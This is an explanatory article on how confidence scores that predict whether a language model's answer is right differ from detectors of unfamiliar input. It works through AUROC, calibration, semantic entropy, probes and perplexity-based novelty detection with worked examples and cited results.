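# Predicting whether a language model's answer is right versus detecting unfamiliar input

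## Two different questions about the same input

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its prose is equally fluent whether the content is true or false, so people who deploy these models add scores that the surrounding system uses to decide which outputs to pass on and which to hold back. A *correctness predictor* is any score used to rank a model's right answers above its wrong ones. A *novelty detector* is any score used to separate inputs that resemble some body of training data from inputs that do not. Researchers usually call a novelty detector an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

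The two scores often agree because models tend to do worse on unfamiliar material. They measure different things, though, and a model can answer a familiar question incorrectly or an unfamiliar one correctly.

### What a language model outputs, and what it learned from

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At every step it computes a number, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The system takes the most likely token, or samples one, appends it to the text and repeats. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each step as classification, with the tokens as the classes. An ordinary image classifier has at most a few thousand classes, while a language model has hundreds of thousands and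 chooses among them again for every token. The probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and no part of the procedure checks whether the finished answer is true.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual stages of training. Developers train a base model to predict the next token, fine-tune it on examples of following instructions, optimise it against human feedback and, more recently, optimise it against rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. "The training data" can therefore mean several different things, so anyone who calls an input unfamiliar has to name the data they are comparing it with, called the *reference distribution*. This might be the pretraining corpus, a fine-tuning set, or the labelled examples used to fit a correctness predictor. An input is *in-distribution* if it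 comes from the reference distribution and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. Specifying the reference distribution for a large model is hard in practice because the corpora are often proprietary and too big to summarise.

### Two questions and their labels

Whether an answer is right depends on both the input and the answer. Liu and colleagues write the set of all factually correct responses to a prompt *x* as *Y\*(x)*, and count a response *y* as a hallucination when it falls outside that set. To grade a correctness predictor, a researcher needs an answer key or a judge to use in its place.

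Whether an input is unlike the training data depends on the input and a reference distribution, not on the model's answer. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input *x* as out-of-distribution when *p(x)* < *ε*, where *p* is the probability density of the reference data and *ε* is a small cutoff. Nobody can compute that density exactly for natural language, so benchmark builders label inputs by their source. In one of the paper's tests, the model had learned to summarise articles from the XSUM dataset. Inputs from XSUM counted as familiar, and inputs from other collections of news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues counted as novel, however well the model summarised them.

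The correctness and novelty labels also change for different reasons. Switching to a better model corrects some wrong answers, but each input remains as novel as before if the reference data hasn't changed. Choosing a different reference distribution changes the novelty labels without affecting the answers.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, recommend defining the distribution according to the application. They distinguish *semantic shift*, where the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, from *covariate shift*, where the classes are the same but the inputs look different, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives sketches. Most OOD research targets semantic shift, because people generally want a model to handle inputs with covariate shift rather than reject them. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk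 uses such as medical imaging, where an operator may want to reject anything that departs from the training data.

### The four combinations

An input can be familiar or novel, and its answer can be right or wrong, so there are four cases. The table gives an invented example of each. The reference distribution is a collection of home-cooking questions used to fine-tune a small assistant.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
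|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | "How many teaspoons are in a US tablespoon?" "Three." | "How many tablespoons are in a US cup?" "Twelve." (It is sixteen.) |
| **Novel input** | "How many strings does a violin have?" "Four." | "How many strings does a standard ukulele have?" "Six." (It is four.) |

A perfect novelty detector would block both questions about instruments and let the incorrect answer of twelve tablespoons through. A perfect correctness predictor would block only the two wrong answers, the ones about tablespoons and the ukulele, so the violin answer would get through. If novelty were measured against the pretraining corpus of a large general model, which presumably contains plenty of text about violins, all four questions would be familiar and the bottom row would be empty.

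### Coverage, risk, AUROC and calibration

*Selective prediction* means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right. If it answers all ten, coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. If only six answers pass the threshold and one of them is wrong, coverage is 60% and risk is one in six, or about 17%. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold varies gives a *risk–coverage curve*, and a smaller area under the curve is better.

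A classifier can avoid most of its errors by declining to answer a minority of inputs. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of its validation images and set a confidence threshold to keep the error below 1%. On separate test images, the classifier answered 78.6% of the time and erred on 0.92% of what it answered. Their method guarantees the chosen error rate with high probability, but only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample used to set the threshold, so the guarantee doesn't cover novel inputs.

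When a test includes novel inputs, researchers have to decide what counts as an error. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) count every out-of-distribution input that the system accepts as a failure, and compute coverage over in-distribution inputs only. Under that rule, the correct answer about the violin would add to the risk. The rule suits a classifier that has no right label for a novel object, but it is a strange way to grade a general assistant. Risk here means only wrong answers, unless an experiment defines it otherwise.

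*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The same scores can have very different AUROCs depending on what counts as "positive". Suppose the four answers in the table have these invented confidences, 0.9 for teaspoons, 0.8 for violin, 0.4 for ukulele and 0.3 for tablespoons. Grading them as a correctness predictor means comparing each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0. Grading them as a novelty detector, with low confidence taken as the sign of novelty, means comparing each familiar input with each novel one. Confidence is higher for teaspoons than for either instrument, but lower for tablespoons than for either, so half the pairs are ranked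 correctly and the AUROC is 0.5. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) calls the two figures "failure-detection" and "novelty-detection" AUROC. When a paper in this literature reports only "AUROC", readers should check which one it means.

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes ten predictions, each with confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, but not if only four are. Full calibration requires this match at every confidence level, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that no practical system achieves it perfectly.

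Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a confidence score. Halving every confidence a calibrated model reports ruins its calibration but keeps its answers in the same order, so its AUROC and risk–coverage curve don't change. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, so its score is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

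### Whether anyone could answer

Some inputs have no definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who writes that a dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone and asks how much to give her. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner left out, so any definite dose is a guess. The wording may be ordinary, so a novelty detector may not flag it. The sensible reply is to ask for the weight, and whoever writes the answer key has to decide in advance whether that counts as right.

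*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, uses *a(x)* for the degree to which a query can be answered, which depends only on the query, and *c(x, y)* for the model's confidence in a particular answer *y*. Answerability resembles novelty in that both depend on the input and not the answer. But answerability isn't defined relative to a reference distribution, so an underspecified question stays underspecified even if the training data contains many similar ones.

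The boundary is blurry in places. Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark covers questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing context or unclear intent, subjective questions, and "stale" questions about events after the model's training. Anyone with a newspaper could answer many of the stale questions, so they show a limit of the model.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell such cases apart. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told each model to answer, say the question was defective, or say it was beyond the model's ability. They scored the last two responses with F1, a measure out of 100 that rewards catching the relevant cases and penalises false alarms. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognising defective questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. On reasoning problems,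 the largest Qwen3 model, from Alibaba, scored 84.8 for recognising its limits, while its "thinking" variant scored 0.0 despite being slightly more accurate (80.0% against 78.9%). Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning leads models to treat problems as solvable. Their test covers only what a model writes about itself, so a score computed from its internal probabilities might do better.

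### How one score came to serve both tasks

Much of the habit of treating error and novelty together comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper distinguished predicting whether a trained classifier will err on a test example from predicting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data, but it proposed the same score for both. That score, *MaxProb* or maximum softmax probability, is the probability a model gives to its top answer. It requires no extra computation, and it tended to be lower both on errors and on out-of-distribution inputs.

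MaxProb is a poor measure of confidence if read directly as a probability. Softmax exponentiates each logit before dividing by the total, so modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is about 0.67. If the first logit rises to 4, the top probability becomes 0.94. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. The baseline still works to some extent because detection only requires genuine digits to score higher than noise.

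Their results already differed between the two tasks. The table lists some of the AUROCs they reported for MaxProb, with the source of the novel inputs in brackets.

| Classifier | Right vs wrong | Familiar vs novel |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.93 | 0.95 (photographs of scenes) |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 0.82 | 0.95 (product reviews) |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 0.89 | 0.75 (5 held-out topics) |
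| Parts of speech, *Wall Street Journal* | 0.96 | 0.80 (tweets), 0.61 (weblogs) |

MaxProb picked out errors on the *Wall Street Journal* text almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at telling weblogs from that text. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data, which makes them a hard test of novelty detection. The paper describes the familiar side of this comparison as correctly classified test examples in one passage and as all test examples in another. If the first description is right, the novelty test excludes familiar inputs that the model got wrong, which are the ones MaxProb would be likely to mistake for unfamiliar inputs.

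A speech experiment in the same paper separates the two tasks more clearly. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed recordings with background noise from places such as restaurants and trains, then gave them to a network that identifies speech sounds. The noise raised the network's error rate only slightly, from 29.69% to 30.43%. MaxProb's AUROC for telling noisy recordings from clean ones was 0.68 for restaurant noise and 0.70 for car noise. A separate module, which they had trained to recognise distorted inputs using other kinds of noise, reached 0.95 and 0.98. The network was about as accurate on the unfamiliar, noisy recordings as on the clean ones, so a score that tracks correctness should be about the same for both.

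Yang and colleagues trace OOD detection research back to this baseline. The two tasks later grew into separate fields with their own benchmarks, and Li, Sha and colleagues now propose giving each task its own score and threshold. Treating novelty as a kind of error made sense for the classifiers that dominated the early work. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier of cats and dogs cannot label an airplane correctly. Under this kind of semantic shift, the novel-and-right cell of the grid is empty, so rejecting every novel input never discards a correct answer. A language model has no fixed list of labels, so it can answer some novel inputs correctly.

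Li, Lu and colleagues object to the shared score even for classifiers. They argue that uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether the input came from outside the training distribution. A classifier can split its probability among several labels when a photograph contains several objects, even if such photographs are common in its training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can also label an airplane confidently if the airplane happens to have the features that distinguish the two animals.

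Liu and colleagues take the opposite view, that OOD detection and hallucination detection both amount to measuring the model's uncertainty, so they adapt two OOD scores to language models. On a set of commonsense questions, the better of the two reached an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.63 for a baseline computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But they graded the scores against an answer key, so the AUROC measures how well each score predicts correctness and doesn't show how well it would separate unfamiliar questions from familiar ones.

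## How a system predicts whether its answer is right

Correctness predictors differ mainly in what they need from the model. The ones that take the least computation use the probabilities the model already computes as it writes. Others ask the model another question, sample extra answers, or take measurements from inside the network.

### The probability of the answer

When a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, the score that takes the least compute is MaxProb, the probability the model assigns to its chosen label. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared it with more compute-intensive scores on 17 datasets, using BERT, a small early language model. One alternative averaged many predictions, each made with different parts of the network switched off. Another trained a second model to predict the first one's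 errors, as Kamath and colleagues had done for question answering. None of the alternatives consistently and considerably beat MaxProb. Most did a little better on familiar data, but all did worse on datasets designed to mislead models.

For free text, an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose every token has probability 0.9. The one-token answer "Paris" scores 0.9, and the six-token answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The longer answer looks much less certain although it makes the same claim.

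*Length normalisation* corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them up:

(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*sᵢ* | *s*₍<ᵢ₎, *x*)

Here *x* is the question, *sᵢ* is the *i*th token of the answer, and *N* is the number of tokens. Both versions of the Paris answer now score log 0.9, or about −0.105. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative of this average, so it ranks answers in reverse order. It is about 1.11 for both versions. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that normalising assumes uncertainty doesn't depend on length. That assumption is doubtful for trivia questions, where the expected answer is short and a long one may be a bad sign.

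An average can also hide one uncertain token, such as a date in an otherwise routine sentence. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, therefore use both the mean and the maximum *entropy* of the model's next-token distributions over the answer. Entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For each of the two values, they find the share of tokens in a reference set of right answers that have lower entropy, then combine the two shares with a geometric mean. Like novelty detection, the method uses a reference set, but it compares the model's uncertainty with that set rather than the content of the input. It requires only the token probabilities from a single answer. It is weak on answers shorter than about ten tokens, and it can't detect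 errors that the model makes with the same low entropy as its right answers.

### Asking the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models grade their own answers. After the model answers, the system shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score, *P(True)*, is the probability the model gives to option A. Computing it requires one more short pass through the model. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the score on short-answer tasks, but helped less with long answers such as computer programs. This also requires generating the samples.

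Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a score called *P(IK)*, for "I know", which estimates, before the model has written anything, whether it will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and graded them. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict those labels from the question. On trivia questions kept out of training, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards computing the score takes only one pass over the question.

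The simplest option is *verbalised confidence*, where the system asks the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. It adds only a few tokens and works with commercial models that return nothing but text.

### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the facts. Asked for the capital of France, a model can split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" while giving almost no probability to any other city. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, tries to measure only the uncertainty about the facts.

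The system first samples several answers to the same question. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if each one entails the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model to judge entailment, and its judgments matched their hand labels about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another. Finally, the system adds up the probability of each cluster *c* and computes the entropy over clusters:

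SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) log *P*(*c* | *x*)

Suppose the question is "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" and the model gives these five answers. The probabilities are invented and length-normalised.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| "1889" | 0.5 | 1889 |
| "It opened in 1889." | 0.4 | 1889 |
| "The tower opened in 1889." | 0.3 | 1889 |
| "1887" | 0.2 | 1887 |
| "In 1899." | 0.1 | 1899 |

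The three clusters have totals of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Length-normalised values can add up to more than 1, so the system divides each total by their sum, 1.5, to get 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is about 0.63. A *discrete* version counts answers instead of using token probabilities, which gives shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.95. The discrete entropy would have been log 5, or 1.61, if the system had treated all five strings as different answers, and zero if all five had meant 1889.

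In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The method requires extra computation, mainly to generate the samples. Ten samples form up to 45 pairs to check for entailment, but the system only has to compare each new answer with one member of each existing cluster.

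The clustering can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the full date on which a television service launched and others gave only the year. The method put them in separate clusters and reported high uncertainty, although the answers agreed. A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy targets what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. If a model repeats the same misconception every time, all the answers land in one cluster and the entropy is zero.

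### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state or activation. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes one of these lists as input. It requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions on which someone has graded the model's answers.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one of the simplest possible probes. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction *w*. A new question with activation *h* gets the score

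(*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. Training took under three minutes on an ordinary processor once they had the activations. The probe worked reasonably well with 160 graded questions, and about 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Across six open models, its AUROC on trivia questions ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, while verbalised confidence ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. A classifier that received only a numerical summary of the question's text, and nothing from inside the model, beat the probe on five of the six models, which is one reason to ask what such probes pick up.

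A score computed before the model answers can save money as well as prevent errors. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained question-only probes on maths and coding problems and used them to send each problem to a suitable model. On one maths benchmark, this matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost. But the probes got worse as the models reasoned for longer. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the linear probe had missed some of the signal.

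Other probes use the activation at the last token of the answer. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that plain logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, averaged an AUROC of 0.952 over three models and three datasets, matching or beating twelve variant designs. That figure is much higher than the others in this section, but the test was also easier to control because the probe had to separate paired examples of factual and hallucinated text rather than judge whatever the model wrote.

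### Ten questions and a risk–coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers in order of confidence, with two invented scores. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the system answered only that question and those above it.

| Score A | Score B | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | Right | 20% | 0% |
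| 0.97 | 0.85 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.96 | 0.75 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.94 | 0.55 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.93 | 0.45 | Wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.92 | 0.40 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.91 | 0.30 | Wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Score A is badly calibrated, since it averages about 0.95 and the model is right 60% of the time. Score B averages 0.60. Both produce the same risk–coverage curve because they put the answers in the same order. The average of the ten risks, which approximates the area under the curve, is 0.19 for both scores, compared with 0.40 on average for a random order and 0.11 for a perfect one. Both scores also rank the right answer higher in 20 of the 24 right–wrong pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

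Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability. If an operator accepts only answers that score at least 0.9, score A lets through all ten answers, four of them wrong, while score B lets through two, both right. An operator who instead sets the threshold for each score using graded examples can get the same results from either.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a real case of a score like A. They had a frontier model estimate its chance of resolving each of a set of mathematical conjectures, then attempt the 87 that passed an audit. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. The estimates still had an AUROC of 0.714, so the conjectures it resolved tended to be ones it had rated higher. This AUROC is rough because it is based on only about nine successes.

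A decent AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold either. If the wrong answer in fourth place in the table moved to the top, the AUROC would fall only to 0.71. Before the move, an operator who wanted a risk below 5% could let the system answer three questions. After it, no threshold would work, because the most confident answer would be wrong. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues for reporting the area under the risk–coverage curve and how closely a system keeps to its target risk. It also finds that adding a correctness probe to an entropy score generally improves selective prediction.

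### Comparisons on recent models

Semantic entropy outperformed self-assessment in 2024, but that lead hasn't held on newer models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares verbalised confidence with discrete semantic entropy in three sets of tests. Each cell below gives the AUROC for verbalised confidence, then for semantic entropy.

| Model | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
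| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 / 0.790 | 0.639 / 0.665 | 0.617 / 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 / 0.727 | 0.659 / 0.656 | 0.748 / 0.697 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 / 0.776 | 0.666 / 0.681 | 0.712 / 0.707 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 / 0.735 | 0.696 / 0.668 | 0.670 / 0.652 |

Verbalised confidence does better in eight of the twelve comparisons, although some of the gaps are tiny. It also takes far less compute. In several rows, the choice of tests affects the results more than the choice of method does. Both scores are mediocre on the second set.

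The same results include calibration error, which researchers compute by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On the third set, verbalised confidence had a calibration error of 0.316 for Qwen and 0.075 for Claude, although Qwen's confidence was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first at 0.103. Gemini was more accurate (82.7% against 76.0%), while Claude had the smaller calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than a constant 50% confidence would score.

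Sampling several answers seems to offer no advantage over one-pass scores in the comparison by Villani and colleagues, who tested 17 methods on ten models and eight question sets. Their own one-pass entropy score was statistically indistinguishable from semantic entropy and other methods that need several samples. With GPT-4o-mini, perplexity beat semantic entropy on all eight sets. On SQuAD, a set of questions written from Wikipedia passages, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.748 and semantic entropy 0.602. They computed AUROC on the same answers that they used to build their own score's reference set, which could inflate its AUROC. That can't explain perplexity's results, because perplexity isn't fitted to any data.

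Which method performs best can also depend on the measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. *Self-consistency*, the share of sampled answers that agree, had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for verbalised confidence. But verbalised confidence did better on area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, scoring 0.30 against 0.44. With only 50 questions, neither difference is reliable. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the model gave a readable confidence figure in only 3 of 50 cases. Those figures averaged 0.92, although the model got most of the problems wrong.

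### When the answer key is wrong

Calculating these AUROCs requires labeling each answer as right or wrong. Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so many researchers have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally meant for summaries. Its score, between 0 and 1, is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Researchers count the answer as right if the score passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

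Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Only one of the six words matches, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.29 and the right answer fails at either threshold. If the reference is that full sentence and the model writes "The capital of France is Lyon", five of the six words match, and the wrong answer passes with a score of 0.83.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded the same answers with a language model as judge. For Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584 under the judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure, but relative to the starting value the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. Some scores rose, including perplexity's on trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 0.733 to 0.789. Giving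 the models example answers to imitate shrank most of the gaps between the ROUGE-L and judge results, presumably because the models' answers then looked more like the references.

Three people also graded 200 of the Mistral answers. The judge's agreement with them was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two automatic graders disagreed, so ROUGE-L's agreement with people is probably higher on ordinary answers.

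*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that grading mistakes unrelated to the confidence score pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. Mistakes are a bigger problem when they and the score both depend on the same thing, such as answer length. The unnormalised probability of an answer falls as the answer gets longer, and ROUGE-L also tends to mark long answers wrong, so the score appears to predict errors when it is partly predicting length.

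Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, and the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Using answer length as the confidence score was competitive under word-overlap grading but came last under language-model judges. *The Illusion of Progress* is more favorable to length and reports that it can rival semantic entropy, so the two papers disagree about how much real information length carries. They agree that language-model judges are closer to human graders.

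Judges can also share biases with the scores, especially when the same model produces both. Villani and colleagues graded all their answers with GPT-4.1 nano, which was also one of the ten models they tested. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) appeared after both critiques but still uses word overlap, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5.

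### Which questions the test used

Even with perfect grading, an AUROC describes only how well a score ranked answers to one collection of questions. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. Adding LAMBADA and other tasks to the training raised the LAMBADA figure to 0.853. The trivia-trained probe from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also varied between tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.880 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.499, no better than chance, on school maths problems. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the original trivia results.

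Semantic entropy needs no graded examples to compute, so it can't overfit to them in this way. But developers still need graded examples to check whether it works and to set the threshold. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on another where the model got nearly everything wrong. A system tested on trivia will still produce a confidence score when a user asks it to interpret a contract, but the trivia test provides no evidence about whether that score is reliable.

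## How a system detects that an input is unlike its training data

The builder of a novelty detector first has to choose its reference distribution. This choice is easy for a model fine-tuned on one dataset, such as a summariser trained on BBC news articles.

### When the reference is most of the web

Deciding which inputs count as unfamiliar is much harder for a model pretrained on a large part of the web. Its training data contains a little of nearly everything, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that this blurs the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, points out that what counts as novel also depends on the model.

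Even huge text corpora can differ widely in how often they contain the same sentence. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted how often 747 sentences from classic novels appear in the pretraining corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia. The counts had a rank correlation of only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo-2 corpus and about ten times in Pythia's.

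An input can be novel in one respect and familiar in others. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) distinguishes unfamiliar knowledge, style and language. The task can also be new, and sometimes only the combination is new. For example, a web corpus presumably contains many sonnets and plenty of tax advice, but very few sonnets about capital gains tax. Whether a request for one counts as out-of-distribution depends on which of these properties the detector measures.

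Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a small model of 25 million parameters from scratch. They trained it only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. Then they added typos to a chosen percentage of the words. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text splits into tokens. This gave them an input feature that was almost certainly absent from the training data and whose frequency they could control. The drawback is that a model this small, trained on children's stories, is very different from a deployed assistant.

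### Perplexity of the input

A system can detect novel input by computing the perplexity of the input, rather than the answer, with a language model trained on the reference data. Text that resembles the reference data should be easy for the model to predict. If the model gives every token of a film review a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every token of a review of a plumber a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20, and the system flags the second review as novel.

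In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared this detector with MaxProb on 14 pairs of datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned a small language model to compute perplexity and a classifier to compute MaxProb, both on the familiar dataset. The table shows four of the pairs. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs, then on novel ones.

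| Familiar data | Novel data | Perplexity AUROC | MaxProb AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another domain (RTE) | 0.946 | 0.787 | 90.1% → 67.5% |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | No right label |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | No right label |

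Perplexity was almost perfect at telling Yelp reviews from film reviews, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews. An operator who used this detector to block novel inputs would discard answers that were right 94% of the time. Perplexity also scored higher on Yelp than on RTE, where the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 22 points. The benchmark scores a detector on how well it identifies which dataset an input came from, so neither result lowers the detector's score.

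The last two rows show semantic shift. A story about an unfamiliar news topic is still written like news, so its perplexity is only a little higher. MaxProb detects this shift better because none of the classifier's labels fits the story well. Arora and colleagues call the change in the first two rows *background shift*, a form of covariate shift, and find that perplexity is generally better at detecting it. They also find that strange input can get a low perplexity if it repeats itself enough, because a language model assigns high probability to continued repetition.

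### Mahalanobis distance

Other detectors look at the model's hidden states. The system turns each reference text into one vector, for example by averaging the final-layer activations over all its tokens. It then fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, to these vectors. The cloud has a centre *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* (MD) of a new vector *z* is

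MD(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

This is technically the squared distance, but papers on novelty detection call it MD, and squaring doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying by *Σ*⁻¹ divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction, so a deviation of two units adds much more to the distance in a direction where the training data hardly varies than in one where it often varies by that much.

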